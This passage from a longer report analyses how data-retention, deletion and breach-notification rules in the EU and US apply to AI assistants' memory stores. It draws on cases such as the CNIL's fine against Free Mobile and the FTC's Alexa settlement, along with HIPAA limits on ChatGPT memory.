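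Free Mobile had also kept millions of former subscribers' records for too long without justification. Delsol Avocats' *CNIL sanctions Free Mobile and Free for various breaches of the GDPR* reports that these covered over 15 million contracts that had ended more than five years earlier, including 3 million that had ended more than ten years earlier. heise online's *Million-euro fine after data breach* reports that these records added to what the attackers obtained. Free Mobile could lawfully keep accounting data for ten years, but it had never separated that data from the rest. The CNIL gave it six months to finish sorting the records and deleting those it could not justify keeping.

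The case shows that a duty to keep some records does not excuse keeping all of them. How much of the fine was for the retention failure is unclear, because the CNIL set one fine for all of Free Mobile's failings and took each company's finances into account. The outcome may also change, as Iliad, which owns both companies, has appealed to France's highest administrative court (Newman, 2026, *Iliad appeals French €42m privacy fine over 2024 cyberattack*).

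The fines look small as a deterrent, totalling €1.75 per exposed contract. If a company puts the chance of such a breach at 0.5% a year, the expected fine is less than one cent per contract per year, and an old record may well be worth more than that in marketing. This calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and possible fines without a breach, all of which make retention more expensive.

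The finding about the email could cause particular trouble for AI providers, because Article 34 requires a company to describe the likely consequences of a breach, and with a memory store these differ between users and are hard to list. A general warning to everyone might repeat Free's mistake and add to the warnings that people may already ignore. The AEPD notes that breaches in Spain in 2025 led to more than 200 million notices to individuals, about four for each person. A company need not notify people if encryption makes the stolen data unreadable to the thief. This exemption would usually cover a provider whose users hold the keys, as with Proton's Lumo.

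### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. About 20 states have their own, and they differ most in how they define necessity. Virginia, for example, limits collection to what a company reasonably needs for the purposes it has disclosed, so a company that discloses a broad purpose can collect broadly. Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, limits collection to what is needed for the product or service the person requested, and allows companies to use sensitive data only where strictly necessary. If an assistant saved a user's diagnosis without being asked, the company would find that harder to defend in Maryland.

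California's definition of personal information covers anything that a company could reasonably link to a person or household, and expressly includes inferences that a company draws to build a profile. Jarin and colleagues based the 83 attributes in their audit on this definition. A 2024 amendment added that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it, which makes it difficult to claim that embeddings fall outside the law. Businesses must also tell people how long they intend to keep each category of data, or how they decide that period.

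The right to deletion is narrower. In California, it covers information that a business collected from the person, so a business could argue that it can keep a summary it wrote itself. Californians can also send one deletion request to many companies through a state platform, which Jarin and colleagues mention among the tools for exercising these rights. But the platform covers data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, and an AI assistant's provider is not normally a data broker.

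US breach-notification laws may leave out much of what a memory store contains. Every state requires companies to notify people of breaches, but most of these laws apply only to listed kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers, bank details with a password or, in some states, medical information. The theft of a note about someone's failing marriage might not require notice, whereas the GDPR covers any personal data.

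Federal regulators have acted at least once over an assistant's data retention. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that its voice assistant Alexa had kept children's recordings indefinitely. The Federal Trade Commission said Amazon had also failed to remove the written transcripts from all its databases after parents asked for deletion. The same failure to delete derived copies affects AI memory, but the commission relied mainly on a law protecting children under 13, which does not help adult users.

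The US federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. Those companies must sign a business associate agreement. HIPAA does not generally cover someone who types their own symptoms into a personal ChatGPT account. OpenAI signs business associate agreements for some of its services, but it excludes ChatGPT's improved memory and tells users not to enter protected health information when they use it. The feature is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated company workspaces, though an administrator can make it available. The exclusion still applies when memory is limited to a single project. A hospital that turns the feature on therefore relies on its staff to keep patient information out of those chats.

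Zweifel-Keegan observes that dozens of state chatbot bills address safety, especially for children, but few address privacy. A model bill from the Consumer Federation of America would cover users' access to their chat logs, the sale of those logs and the use of chatbots' inferences for advertising. Zweifel-Keegan warns that a law limited to "inputs" and "outputs" may miss some risks, because assistants also process data that is neither. *When your AI knows you better than anyone* describes a similar position in much of the world, where the law treats prompts like any other cloud data.

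### Where the rules are hardest to enforce

A regulator can only judge whether data is necessary for a given purpose, and the company defines that purpose. The ICO says it is still unclear which technical measures will let agents work well while using only appropriate data. Until a regulator or court rules on a case about a consumer assistant, one company can keep chats for 18 months and another indefinitely, and both can call that period necessary.

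Deletion is harder to check in an AI tool's memory than in a contract database. At Free Mobile, an inspector could compare the date each contract ended with the date of the inspection. A sentence in a memory derived from chats may draw on several years of them, and without a record of its sources nobody can tell when its retention period should have ended. None of the regulators described here has set a standard test for deletion. In draft guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues, the UK regulator acknowledges that erasing facts a model learned in training may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

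Record-keeping duties give controllers a reason to keep more data. The GDPR requires a controller to be able to prove that it complies, and the AEPD asks organisations to log what information an agent's reasoning used, which sources it consulted, and what it sent to and received from outside services. It also warns that logs can turn into excessive surveillance and make a breach worse. The AEPD's advice on shared components helps, because the content is then kept in one log per task, under the controller's own rules, instead of in every supplier's systems. That log still contains the door code that Alice asked her assistant to forget, unless it records only an identification number for the code.

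Courts can also require companies to keep data, as a US court did when it ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats. The right to erasure does not apply when a company needs the data for a legal claim or must keep them under EU or member-state law. A US court order does not automatically count as such a law, so a provider that serves both regions may have to disobey either the order or EU law, or negotiate an exception for European users, as happened in OpenAI's case.
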